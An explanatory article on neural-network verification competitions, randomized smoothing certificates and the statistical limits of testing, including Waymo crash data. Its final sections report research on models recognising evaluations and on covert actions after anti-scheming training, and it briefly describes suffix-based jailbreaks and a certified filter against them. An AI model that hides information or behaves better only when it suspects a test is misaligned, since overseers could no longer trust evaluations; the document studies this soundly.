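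Certified accuracy is also an average over a particular test set. It suggests how often similar new images would be certified, but an operator who wants a guarantee for a specific new image has to run the verifier again. Most checks finish within the time limit, but the rest can run for 1,000 seconds, which is too long for a car to wait.

### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers run to many thousands of lines of code and contain flaws like other programs. In the main part of the competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, produced 955 of these, which its developer traced to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Of the rest, NeuralSAT produced 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14 and ACT 10. The figures don't separate bad counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time, from false proofs,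 which may put an unsafe system into use.

False proofs are also harder to catch than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the organisers usually learn that a proof is false only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. If no other tool finds one, the false proof earns full points.

This may have happened with the vision transformers. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, and those in the published timings took about a second each. No other tool reported more than α,β-CROWN's 123. On a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, where other tools found eight counterexamples, ACT found one and received seven penalties. Its transformer results could still come from a much better method. The transformer benchmark leaves out most images with known counterexamples, so its designers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's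 200 reported proofs still affected the ranking by setting the top score on that benchmark and reducing the winner's to 61.5.

The α,β-CROWN team had earlier found a rival verifier, Marabou, to be unsound on the same networks, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). Marabou translated the question for Gurobi, a commercial solver that the Marabou team had not written. Gurobi sometimes reported that no solution existed when there should have been a counterexample, which undermined Marabou's proofs.

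Two benchmarks test whether the verifiers' answers are correct. One encodes 100 logic formulas as ReLU networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does, and its designer knows in advance that exactly 50 of them can be satisfied. Four tools, including the top two, got all 100 right, while SuperSimple received its 14 penalties on this benchmark. The other, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that gradient-based searches tend to miss. NeuralSAT settled 27 of the 60 instances and received eight penalties.

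The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, and their tool received its only penalty of the main competition on that benchmark. No other tool settled that instance, so the penalty was presumably for a counterexample that failed the organisers' check, not for a false proof. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, settled the other 59 of the benchmark's 60 instances, more than any other tool. Passing such tests is good evidence that a verifier is sound, much like CompCert's record against random programs, but it doesn't prove soundness.

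Rounding causes disputes even when no one has made a programming mistake. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a condition by a tiny margin, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right, one about the exact property and the other about a slightly relaxed version. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its conditions exactly. A tool still earns points for a counterexample whose output narrowly misses its conditions, but that counterexample can't be used against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that their reference calculation also rounds, so an answer very close to the boundary may depend on the software that runs the network.

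People would need to trust a verifier much less if it wrote out its proof as a certificate for a separate program to check. For the example with two ReLU nodes, the certificate would record the split at x = 0 and the calculation that limits y to 0.5 in each half. The checker would confirm that the two halves cover every input and that the arithmetic is right. It would not have to reproduce the verifier's method for choosing the split, so it could be short enough for people to inspect closely or even prove correct. Certificates can be very long, since a search with 1.5 million splits ends in more than 1.5 million cases. Ladner and colleagues describe them as a growing area of research and a longer-term goal for the competition, which did not yet require them in 2026.

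Certificates will matter more as AI models write more of the verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University produced Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it came second in the competition. It settled 3,108 instances in the main part, 56 fewer than the winner, and received no penalties. Bak also helps to organise the competition, but the scoring is automatic and the results are public. The lack of penalties is impressive for such a new program, but it depends on other tools' ability to find Vibecheck's mistakes. Fewer people may also have read its code than an older verifier's.

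### Three years of results

The competition has grown, as the reports by Brix and colleagues for 2024, Kaulen and colleagues for 2025 and Ladner and colleagues for 2026 show:

| Year | Verifiers ranked | Main benchmarks | Additional benchmarks | First, second and third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 | 12 | 8 | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou |
| 2025 | 7 | 16 | 9 | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT |
| 2026 | 13 | 24 | 6 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT |

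More teams and benchmarks mean more interest in the problem, not necessarily better verifiers. Scores from different years are not comparable, because each depends on that year's benchmarks and best rival tool, and the rules for counterexamples have changed too. The choice of computers stayed the same for all three years, so the organisers could measure progress by keeping some instances fixed. Ladner and colleagues list benchmarks for this purpose among their ideas for the future.

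The rankings partly reflect programming mistakes. NeuralSAT was last in 2024, second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. It would have come third in 2026 without its 94 penalties.

There are still signs of progress. One benchmark was created because many older instances had become too easy or remained too hard. Its instances use networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided nodes, and the two leading verifiers settled all 120 of them. Researchers can also state more kinds of property. The standard specification language could previously describe only one run of one network. A new version, released in 2026, can relate several networks or two runs of the same one, which is necessary for a rule such as "if this input rises, the output must not fall". None of this shows that useful properties can be proved for much larger networks than in 2024.

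### Attempts on language

The benchmark closest to a chatbot is safeNLP. It covers users asking whether they are talking to a machine and users asking for medical advice, two situations in which a wrong reply could do harm. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns each sentence into a list of numbers. A small network with 128 hidden nodes then classifies the list, and only this network has to be verified.

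To state a property, the designers take a sentence and produce variants that should mean the same, by changing characters or words or by having another language model rephrase it. They convert each variant into 30 numbers and find the smallest box that contains them all. The network has the property if it classifies every point in the box correctly. The two leading verifiers settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

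Both kinds of answer have limits when the inputs are sentences. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers every variant that the designers generated, but another user's wording may fall outside the box. The proof also takes the numbers from Sentence-BERT as given, so it establishes nothing about the larger model. The designers suggest that a verified classifier could screen messages before they reach a bigger system. This use is realistic as long as nobody mistakes the proof about the classifier for a proof about the bigger system.

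Proofs about the language model itself would have to deal with attention and normalisation in many layers. They would also need a suitable set of inputs, and words, unlike pixels, cannot change by small amounts. If each of 20 words in a question has five acceptable substitutes, there are 6²⁰ versions of the question, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. A verifier can enclose all of them in a box and calculate bounds, but the box will also contain many points that match no wording, and the proof may fail because of those points. NeuralSAT's developers have begun to work on bounds for such models in a 2026 paper, which Ladner and colleagues cite as *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models*.

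Another approach tries to prove how often a model is right rather than how stable a single answer is. Suppose a small transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should name the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can run the model on all of them and find its exact accuracy. This proof needs no insight into how the model works, but each extra number in the input multiplies the required runs by 64.

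A compact proof saves work by using knowledge from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network do. If researchers find that the attention weights strongly favour larger numbers, they can check only the largest number and the runner-up, and allow for the worst effect that the other two could have. That leaves about 2,000 pairs to check. This makes the proof less precise, because the worst effect may never occur together with the worst pair, and the proved accuracy may be well below the true accuracy. A rough explanation leaves more unexplained effects to allow for, so the proved accuracy also measures how good the explanation is. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, which is too many to run. A useful proof for such inputs would need an explanation that covers nearly everything the model does and a definition of a correct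 answer.

### Size and meaning

A language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, has about 50 times as many weights as VGG-16 and over 90,000 times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. The transformers are the more relevant comparison because language models also use attention. Weight counts are only a rough guide, as the VGG-16 results show, and a verifier might well prove something about one small change to a large model's input. But the winning verifier failed on over a third of the selected images for the two small transformers, which have only two or three layers, even with a change of 1/255. A language model has dozens of layers, and the uncertainty about each fragment of text it writes can carry over into the next.

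Even with a much faster verifier, engineers would still have to decide what to prove. Pixels don't have the plain meaning that flight states do, so for images engineers usually prove robustness to small changes in brightness. Such proofs provide little evidence about how a network handles fog, dirt or an unfamiliar street. A benchmark on camera movement is closer to a real disturbance, and the best tools settled 99 of its 100 instances, but it covers only shifts of around a hundredth of a millimetre and turns of around 0.00025 degrees.

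Some researchers narrow this gap with a second network that generates images. In one benchmark, a generator turns an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, together with two numbers for the surroundings, into a camera image, and a controller steers by that image. A verifier treats the two networks as one, so it can prove limits on the steering for a range of positions and headings, which an engineer understands, instead of a range of pixel values. Nine of the 13 verifiers settled all 60 instances in this benchmark.

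The proof now depends on the generator, which is itself a learned system. If the generator never produces an image of a wet taxiway reflecting the terminal lights, the proof does not cover that taxiway, however many positions it includes. The quadrotor benchmark similarly uses a small network to approximate the physics of flight. In both cases engineers have replaced a condition that nobody could write down with one that a computer can handle, and they have to test how closely the replacement matches the world.

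## What can be certified by adding random noise?

Randomized smoothing gives robustness guarantees for networks far too large for bound propagation, but the guarantees are statistical and cover only small changes. The method classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a short formula gives a distance within which no change to the input can change the result. Researchers usually test the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The best classifiers are correct, with a guarantee, on about 70% of the photographs at a distance of 0.5 and about 40% at a distance of 2. For text, similar methods can guarantee that a classification stays the same when a few words change, but researchers are still far from certifying what a chatbot writes.

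### From votes to a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, the base classifier, and build a second classifier g from it:

g(x) = the class that f most often gives to x + noise

The noise is a separate random number for each brightness value in the image, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 is heavy noise.

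Let p be the share of all possible noisy copies of x that f assigns to the winning class. If p is more than one half, g gives the same answer for every image closer to x than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the brightness values. The perturbation radius ε in the earlier sections limited the change in each value separately.

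To see why the formula holds, picture the noisy copies as a cloud of points around x, and suppose f calls 99% of the cloud "cat". An attacker who moves x by a distance r moves the whole cloud. How many cat votes this costs depends on where f's other answers lie, which nobody knows for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case. The attacker gains most if the points that f does not call "cat" lie where the moved cloud is densest compared with the original one, which is as far as possible in the direction of the move. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. If 1% of the original cloud lies beyond the boundary, the boundary must be 2.33σ from x. After the move, the share of cat votes is

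Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This share of the votes stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other base classifier with the same votes around x keeps at least as many votes after the move as this one does.

The argument uses only f's votes, so it doesn't matter how many weights the network has or whether it contains the attention and normalisation layers that make bound propagation so loose. But Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be certified from the votes alone, because f might be the flat-boundary classifier, for which g's answer changes just beyond R.

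### A worked example

Nobody can run f on every possible noisy copy, so the program estimates p from a sample. It uses 100 copies to guess which class f returns most often, then counts how many times f returns that class on 100,000 fresh copies. It uses this count to calculate a lower confidence bound on p, which has at most a 0.001 probability of being too high. If the bound is not above one half, the program abstains.

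Suppose that σ is 0.5 and all 100,000 copies vote alike. If the true share were p, this would happen with probability p¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The lower bound is the p for which that probability is 0.001, the same reasoning that bounds a failure rate after a run of tests without a failure:

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993
R ≈ 0.5 × 3.81 ≈ 1.9

Less decisive votes give much smaller radii:

| Votes for the winner | R, with σ = 0.5 |
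|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 |
| 99% | 1.1 |
| 80% | 0.4 |
| 60% | 0.1 |

A unanimous vote is the best possible result, so no image can be certified beyond 1.9 with these settings. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 2.2. Heavier noise raises the limit faster than adding copies does, but it makes the copies harder to classify.

ImageNet classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values. Within a distance of 1.9, an attacker could turn one black pixel white, change 100 values by 48 steps each on the usual 0-to-255 scale, or change every value by about 1.2 steps. Most such changes are hard to see. The noise moves the image a distance of about 194, roughly a hundred times as far. Cohen and colleagues suggest that these large random changes drown out the attacker's small one.

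The 0.001 is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise makes the program report too large a radius. No attack within a correct radius can change g's answer, so 0.001 is not the chance that an attack succeeds. Someone who certifies 10,000 images should expect up to ten false certificates on average, without knowing which they are. Reducing the error level to one in a million would lower R in the example only from 1.91 to 1.82.

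### Results on full-size photographs

For smoothing, certified accuracy at a given distance is the share of test inputs that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least that distance. Few ordinary classifiers can label images under such heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. In 2019, smoothing was the only method that could certify anything on full-size ImageNet photographs. *LipNeXt* (2026) has since obtained deterministic guarantees on them with networks of about a billion weights.

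Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided the special training. They cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise and normally used to generate pictures. An ordinary classifier then labelled the cleaned copy. The certificate still holds because f can be any procedure, including two networks in a row. The team ran the diffusion model for a single step. The usual long sequence of steps produced sharper pictures but added false details, which caused the classifier to make errors.

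Later methods adapt the networks to each other. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) trains existing models further for use with a denoiser. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained one network to act as both denoiser and classifier. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) let the noise level vary from image to image.

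| Method | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Further training with a denoiser (2024) | 71.9% | 60.1% | 39.4% |
| One network for both tasks (January 2025) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Noise level chosen per image (December 2025) | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The largest gain came in 2022, and neither 2025 method beats the 2024 one at any of these distances. The 2019 and January 2025 figures come from 500 photographs each and the 2022 figures from 1,000, so chance could move them by three or four points. The difference between 71.1% and 71.9% could therefore be chance, but the gain at a distance of 2 looks real. Lei and colleagues report beating the 2022 method, but they re-ran it with a smaller classifier, which lowered its certified share at a distance of 0.5 to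 61.0%. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, also claim new best results on ImageNet, from training the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes.

The first four rows make the method look better than it is, because each figure uses the noise level that works best at that distance. An operator has to pick one noise level before knowing what an attacker will do. In 2022 the classifier behind the 71.1% certified nothing at a distance of 1, because its noise was too light for even a unanimous vote to certify that distance. The classifier behind the 29.5% labelled only 60% of unaltered photographs correctly.

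Sun and colleagues address this with a second smoothed network that chooses the noise level for each image. An attacker might then try to change the noise level instead of the label, so they also certify the choice of noise level, take the smaller of the two radii and add the two error probabilities. All the figures in their row come from a single system, which also labels 74% of unaltered photographs correctly. In their tests, the best fixed noise level still did better at each of the three distances.

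### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies only to the vote, g, so a company that certifies g but installs f alone to save computing time has no guarantee. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks within a distance of 0.5 often bring the accuracy of unprotected classifiers close to zero.

Voting is slow. In 2019, certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. Predicting without calculating a radius needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. The denoiser makes each run slower. Using the same hardware and 10,000 copies for each method, Lei and colleagues measured almost four minutes per photograph for the 2022 method and 52 minutes for the slowest of its successors, compared with 6 seconds for a smaller version of their own network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for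 Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports making certification nearly ten times as fast by calculating the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network. This helps most where the approximation is good, and it loses some of the appeal of a method that requires no information about f.

An attacker can also exploit the abstentions by moving an image almost as far as the certified radius. This may bring the vote close to a tie, so that the program usually gives no answer. The certificate still holds, but a car that gets no answer about a stop sign may be no safer than one that gets a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that a stricter certificate could require a clear margin of votes throughout the radius, which would make the radius smaller. Each prediction also has a chance of up to 0.001 of naming the wrong class, so an attacker who can submit the same borderline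 image thousands of times may eventually get a wrong answer.

Many harmless changes to a photograph lie far outside the radius. Brightening the whole image by 1% of the range moves it a distance of 3.9, twice the radius of 1.9 in the example. Shifting it sideways by one pixel moves it about 19 if neighbouring values typically differ by 0.05. Rotation and rain usually move it further. Pixel distance also doesn't reflect what a change means, so a patch of dirt in a corner counts as much as one across the number on a speed sign.

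Normal noise also suits Euclidean distance better than other measures. Suppose an attacker may change each of d values by up to ε. The largest such change has Euclidean length ε√d, so a certificate of radius R covers it only if ε is below R/√d. Other shapes of noise don't remove the problem if the noise is independent for each value. A small shift in every value gives d separate pieces of evidence, which together are √d times as strong as one, so the noise must be √d times heavier to hide the shift. Larger images partly make up for this, because people and classifiers can average over neighbouring pixels and so tolerate heavier noise.

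A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by up to 2/255 moves the image a distance of less than 0.44, so a certificate at 0.5 covers all such changes. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of these images at 0.5, about the same as the 66.0% that bound propagation with branch and bound certifies at 2/255. Their classifier was also right on 91% of unaltered images, compared with 84% for the classifier certified by bound propagation, though some of the advantage comes from training on a much larger collection of images. Changes of up to 8/255 can move an image a distance of 1.74. In the main comparison by Sun and colleagues, no smoothed classifier certified more than 8.8% of images at 1.75, while the deterministic method certifies 35.5% at 8/255.

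### Deleting words instead of adding noise

Smoothing doesn't require normally distributed noise, so it can also be applied to words, which have no brightness to change. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) sets out a general form that allows any kind of random change, as long as the changes are strong enough that random copies of the original and of the attacked version look much alike.

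For text, one option is to delete words at random and classify what remains. Suppose each word survives with probability q, and an attacker replaces k words. With probability (1 − q)ᵏ, all the replaced words disappear, and what remains is the same as it would have been without the attack. The winner's share of votes after the attack is therefore at least

p − (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ)

With p = 0.95 and q = 0.1, the winner keeps at least 54% of the votes after five replacements, but the guarantee fails at six. The classifier receives only a tenth of the text each time, which may be enough to recognise the tone of a 200-word film review but is hardly enough to understand a 20-word question. *AdaptDel* (2025) develops smoothing by deletion with an adaptable deletion rate, which makes sense because the tolerable rate depends so much on the text.

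Other methods replace words with a blank marker or with synonyms. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) cites certificates of both kinds. A guarantee based on synonyms covers only the substitutions on its list. *CluCERT* (2025) adds denoising to smoothing for language models, much as the diffusion method did for images.

These certificates work poorly against a common attack on chatbots, which appends a string of odd-looking words to a forbidden request. By the formula above, with p = 0.95, the program would have to delete about 97% of the prompt to cover a 20-word suffix. A filter can guarantee protection against suffixes without any noise. It checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last word, then without its last two, and so on up to 20, and blocks the request if any version looks harmful. One of these versions is the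 original request, so if the filter recognises that as harmful, no suffix of up to 20 words can hide it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, which *CluCERT* cites, takes this approach.

The guarantee depends on the filter's accuracy, and it doesn't cover attacks that add 21 or more words or rephrase the request itself. Checking 21 versions of each prompt also produces more false alarms than checking one. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its errors on the 21 versions were independent, it would block 19% of harmless prompts. The true figure would be lower because the versions resemble each other.

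A text certificate can guarantee a mistake, because replacing a single word, such as "safe" with "unsafe", can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A classifier certified against five replaced words must give the same answer before and after that change, even if the correct answer is different. For images, researchers choose distances too small to alter what the picture shows, but even a limit of one replaced word doesn't ensure that every text keeps its meaning.

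### Language models that write answers

Randomized smoothing counts how often a model gives the same answer to noisy copies of an input, but free-text answers are rarely identical. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore adds a classifier that sorts the answers of a model that takes both images and text into categories. If nearly all the answers fall into one category, such as harmless, the usual formula gives a radius around the input within which that category keeps the majority. The wording can still vary within the radius, and the certificate relies on the classifier's sorting. Because the certificate covers only the majority over many noisy copies, a single answer may still fall into another category.

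The same paper reports that certification usually requires tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is too many for large models. If one answer took two seconds, 100,000 answers would take over two days on one machine. The paper therefore examines how the radius shrinks with fewer samples. In the worked example above, 1,000 unanimous votes would give a radius of 1.2 instead of 1.9, so an operator could keep almost two thirds of the radius with a hundredth of the samples.

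*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses only 200 noisy copies of each input, for a system that labels network traffic. In tests, the system withstood attacks up to 30 percentage points more often than its certificates required. The paper attributes this wide margin to the small number of copies, which makes the bound conservative. The attacks may also have been weak, because the researchers designed them against a different model. The paper warns that the comparison is only a check for consistency, because the attacks were limited in how much they could change each value, while the certificates limit the Euclidean distance of the whole change.

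Certificates are easier to obtain against random changes than against deliberate ones. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) considers random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning. It finds that these changes shift a model's internal values in a consistent direction, and that correcting the shift increases the share of examples that can be certified. This helps ordinary users, who phrase the same question in different ways, but does not protect against an attacker, who will look for the rare phrasing that fails. The method also does not yet extend to long answers.

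The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that certification applies most naturally to the parts of a multimodal model that process its input, such as an image encoder. It describes end-to-end certification of text generation and instruction following as still challenging. No certificate based on small changes to an input applies when an attacker leaves the image unchanged and writes a persuasive request.

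## How much can testing establish?

A run of tests without a failure puts an upper limit on a system's failure rate of about three divided by the number of tests. This is enough to check a moderate failure rate, but confirming the rate expected of critical aircraft systems would take hundreds of thousands of years. The limit also assumes that the tests resemble real use, an assumption that fails when conditions change, an adversary picks the inputs, or a model recognises a test. After 271 million miles, there is strong evidence that Waymo's driverless cars have fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers do, but too little evidence to say the same about deaths.

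### From no failures to a failure rate

Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972) that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra allowed exceptions. If a function accepts a limited number of inputs, testing all of them amounts to a proof. This works for a small transformer with 17 million possible inputs, but not for the list function, which has 2⁶⁴ pairs of length and index.

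A sample of the inputs can still limit how often the system fails. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the 3/n limit the rule of three. The 3 is −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, rounded. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n trials would all succeed less than one time in 20. The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one failure, 6.3/n with two and 7.8/n with three.

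Suppose a chatbot gives no harmful answers to 3,000 randomly chosen user requests. With 95% confidence, its rate of harmful answers is below 1 in 1,000. But if it answers 10 million requests a day, it could still give almost 10,000 harmful answers daily.

### Reliability that no test can confirm

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a system fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, engineers would have to run it for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) takes this failure rate from the requirement for catastrophic failures in civil airliners. The requirement is not excessive, since the paper cites an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical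 systems.

The airliner requirement excluded software faults. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recalled their summary of the aviation industry's position, which was that a very low failure probability is necessary, but because nobody can prove it in practice, an insufficient method will do instead. They admitted that some people called this a caricature.

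In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure. If a system has one chance in 10⁹ of failing during a ten-hour flight, the average wait is 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years.

Testing faster than real time helps only if the system normally receives few inputs. If it receives one a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait falls to 1.3 years. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed saves no time. Butler and Finelli add that someone or something must also judge whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. A developer can put millions of questions to a language model in parallel but must still judge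 each answer.

Repairing flaws during the tests doesn't solve the problem either. Testers find the flaws that cause frequent failures first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves reliability less. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and 130th failures, not quite fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

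This helps explain how flaws can survive for decades in software that people test constantly. A fault that appears on average once in 5,000 years of running would still occur about 200 times a year across a million computers. An attacker who knows about the fault can trigger it immediately.

### 271 million driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

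Estimating the death rate of self-driving cars to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the death rate of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not demonstrate safety before the public started using the cars. At the time, Google's fleet of about 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles.

Waymo, the successor to Google's project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* says the company added 50 million miles in three months. At that pace, the total passed 275 million in July. Waymo accumulated these miles by running a taxi service, so most of the evidence about the cars' safety came after the public had begun to ride in them.

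The 275-million-mile requirement assumes no deaths, so reaching that distance does not settle the question. *Data*, an Arizona news report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another driver hit him and left. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of blame, so this death counts too. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

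If that was the only death in the 271 million miles, the best estimate of the rate is 0.37 per 100 million miles, a third of the human rate. But the 95% upper limit is 1.75, well above the human rate. The human figure is a national average that includes freeways and motorcycles, so it is only a rough comparison for city taxis. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

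Less extreme outcomes are frequent enough to measure. Working back from Waymo's percentages and differences gives these counts:

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Three crashes could be partly good luck, but the 95% upper limit for three events is 7.8, which is still 87% fewer than 58. Chance therefore cannot explain the difference, though a wrong estimate of the human rate could explain some of it.

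Waymo builds its human benchmark from police records in the same cities. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and corrects the injury figures by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates are 0.67 and 0.56. The reduction looks larger in San Francisco (90% against 71%) entirely because the human benchmark is higher there. However, the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to erase Waymo's overall advantage.

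An independent study supports the main finding. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that there were 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. The study compared about 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. San Francisco had the best injury results in Waymo's own analysis but is one of the weaker cities in this study. The two studies cover different years and different kinds of crash, which may explain the difference.

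Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports two further objections. Some critics say that the average human drives an older car with fewer sensors, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The first objection matters more to someone comparing a learned driver with a human in an equally modern car than to a passenger choosing between available taxis. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases.

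### When tests do not resemble use

All these limits assume that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. Waymo's analysis covers city streets, so its results don't apply to freeways. In May 2026, according to *Data*, the company paused its freeway service to improve how the cars handle construction sites there, which no amount of driving in central Phoenix could have tested.

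The system must also stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures can show it hasn't. Strictly, that run must start again after each change. Programmers who alter one line can at least argue that the rest of the program behaves as before, but retraining a network may change every weight.

The assumption fails when an adversary chooses the inputs. The rule of three limits the share of inputs that fail, but an attacker needs only one of them. Suppose that one in 10¹² small changes to an image fools a classifier. A million random changes would almost certainly include none of these, but an attacker who follows the gradient might find one in seconds. Testers can attack the system themselves, but a failed attack does not show that other attacks would fail. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had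 survived their designers' own attacks.

A language model may recognise a test and behave differently, which ordinary software rarely does. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one test and one real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing.

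Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for instance by hiding information from its users, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's written reasoning also included more frequent remarks that it might be in a test. Adding such remarks to the reasoning made covert actions rarer, and removing them made covert actions more common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. Both studies used models from 2025, so their figures are a poor guide to how well newer models recognise a test.

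The rule of three gives too low a limit on the failure rate when a model recognises some tests and behaves better in them. If the model never misbehaves in a test it recognises, and it recognises a share r of the tests, the failure rate in testing is 1 − r times the true rate. When r is 90%, a model that misbehaves once in 100 real cases does so only once in 1,000 tests. If it recognises every test, it will pass them all. Testers can remove obvious clues by replaying real conversations, but they may have no real examples of the dangerous situations that worry them most.

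### Predicting rare failures from a small sample

If direct testing takes too long, researchers can try to extrapolate. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. On a logarithmic scale the decline was roughly a straight line, which suggested that 23 repairs would make the program reliable enough for a ten-hour flight. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, so there was no practical way to complete the repairs or check the estimate.

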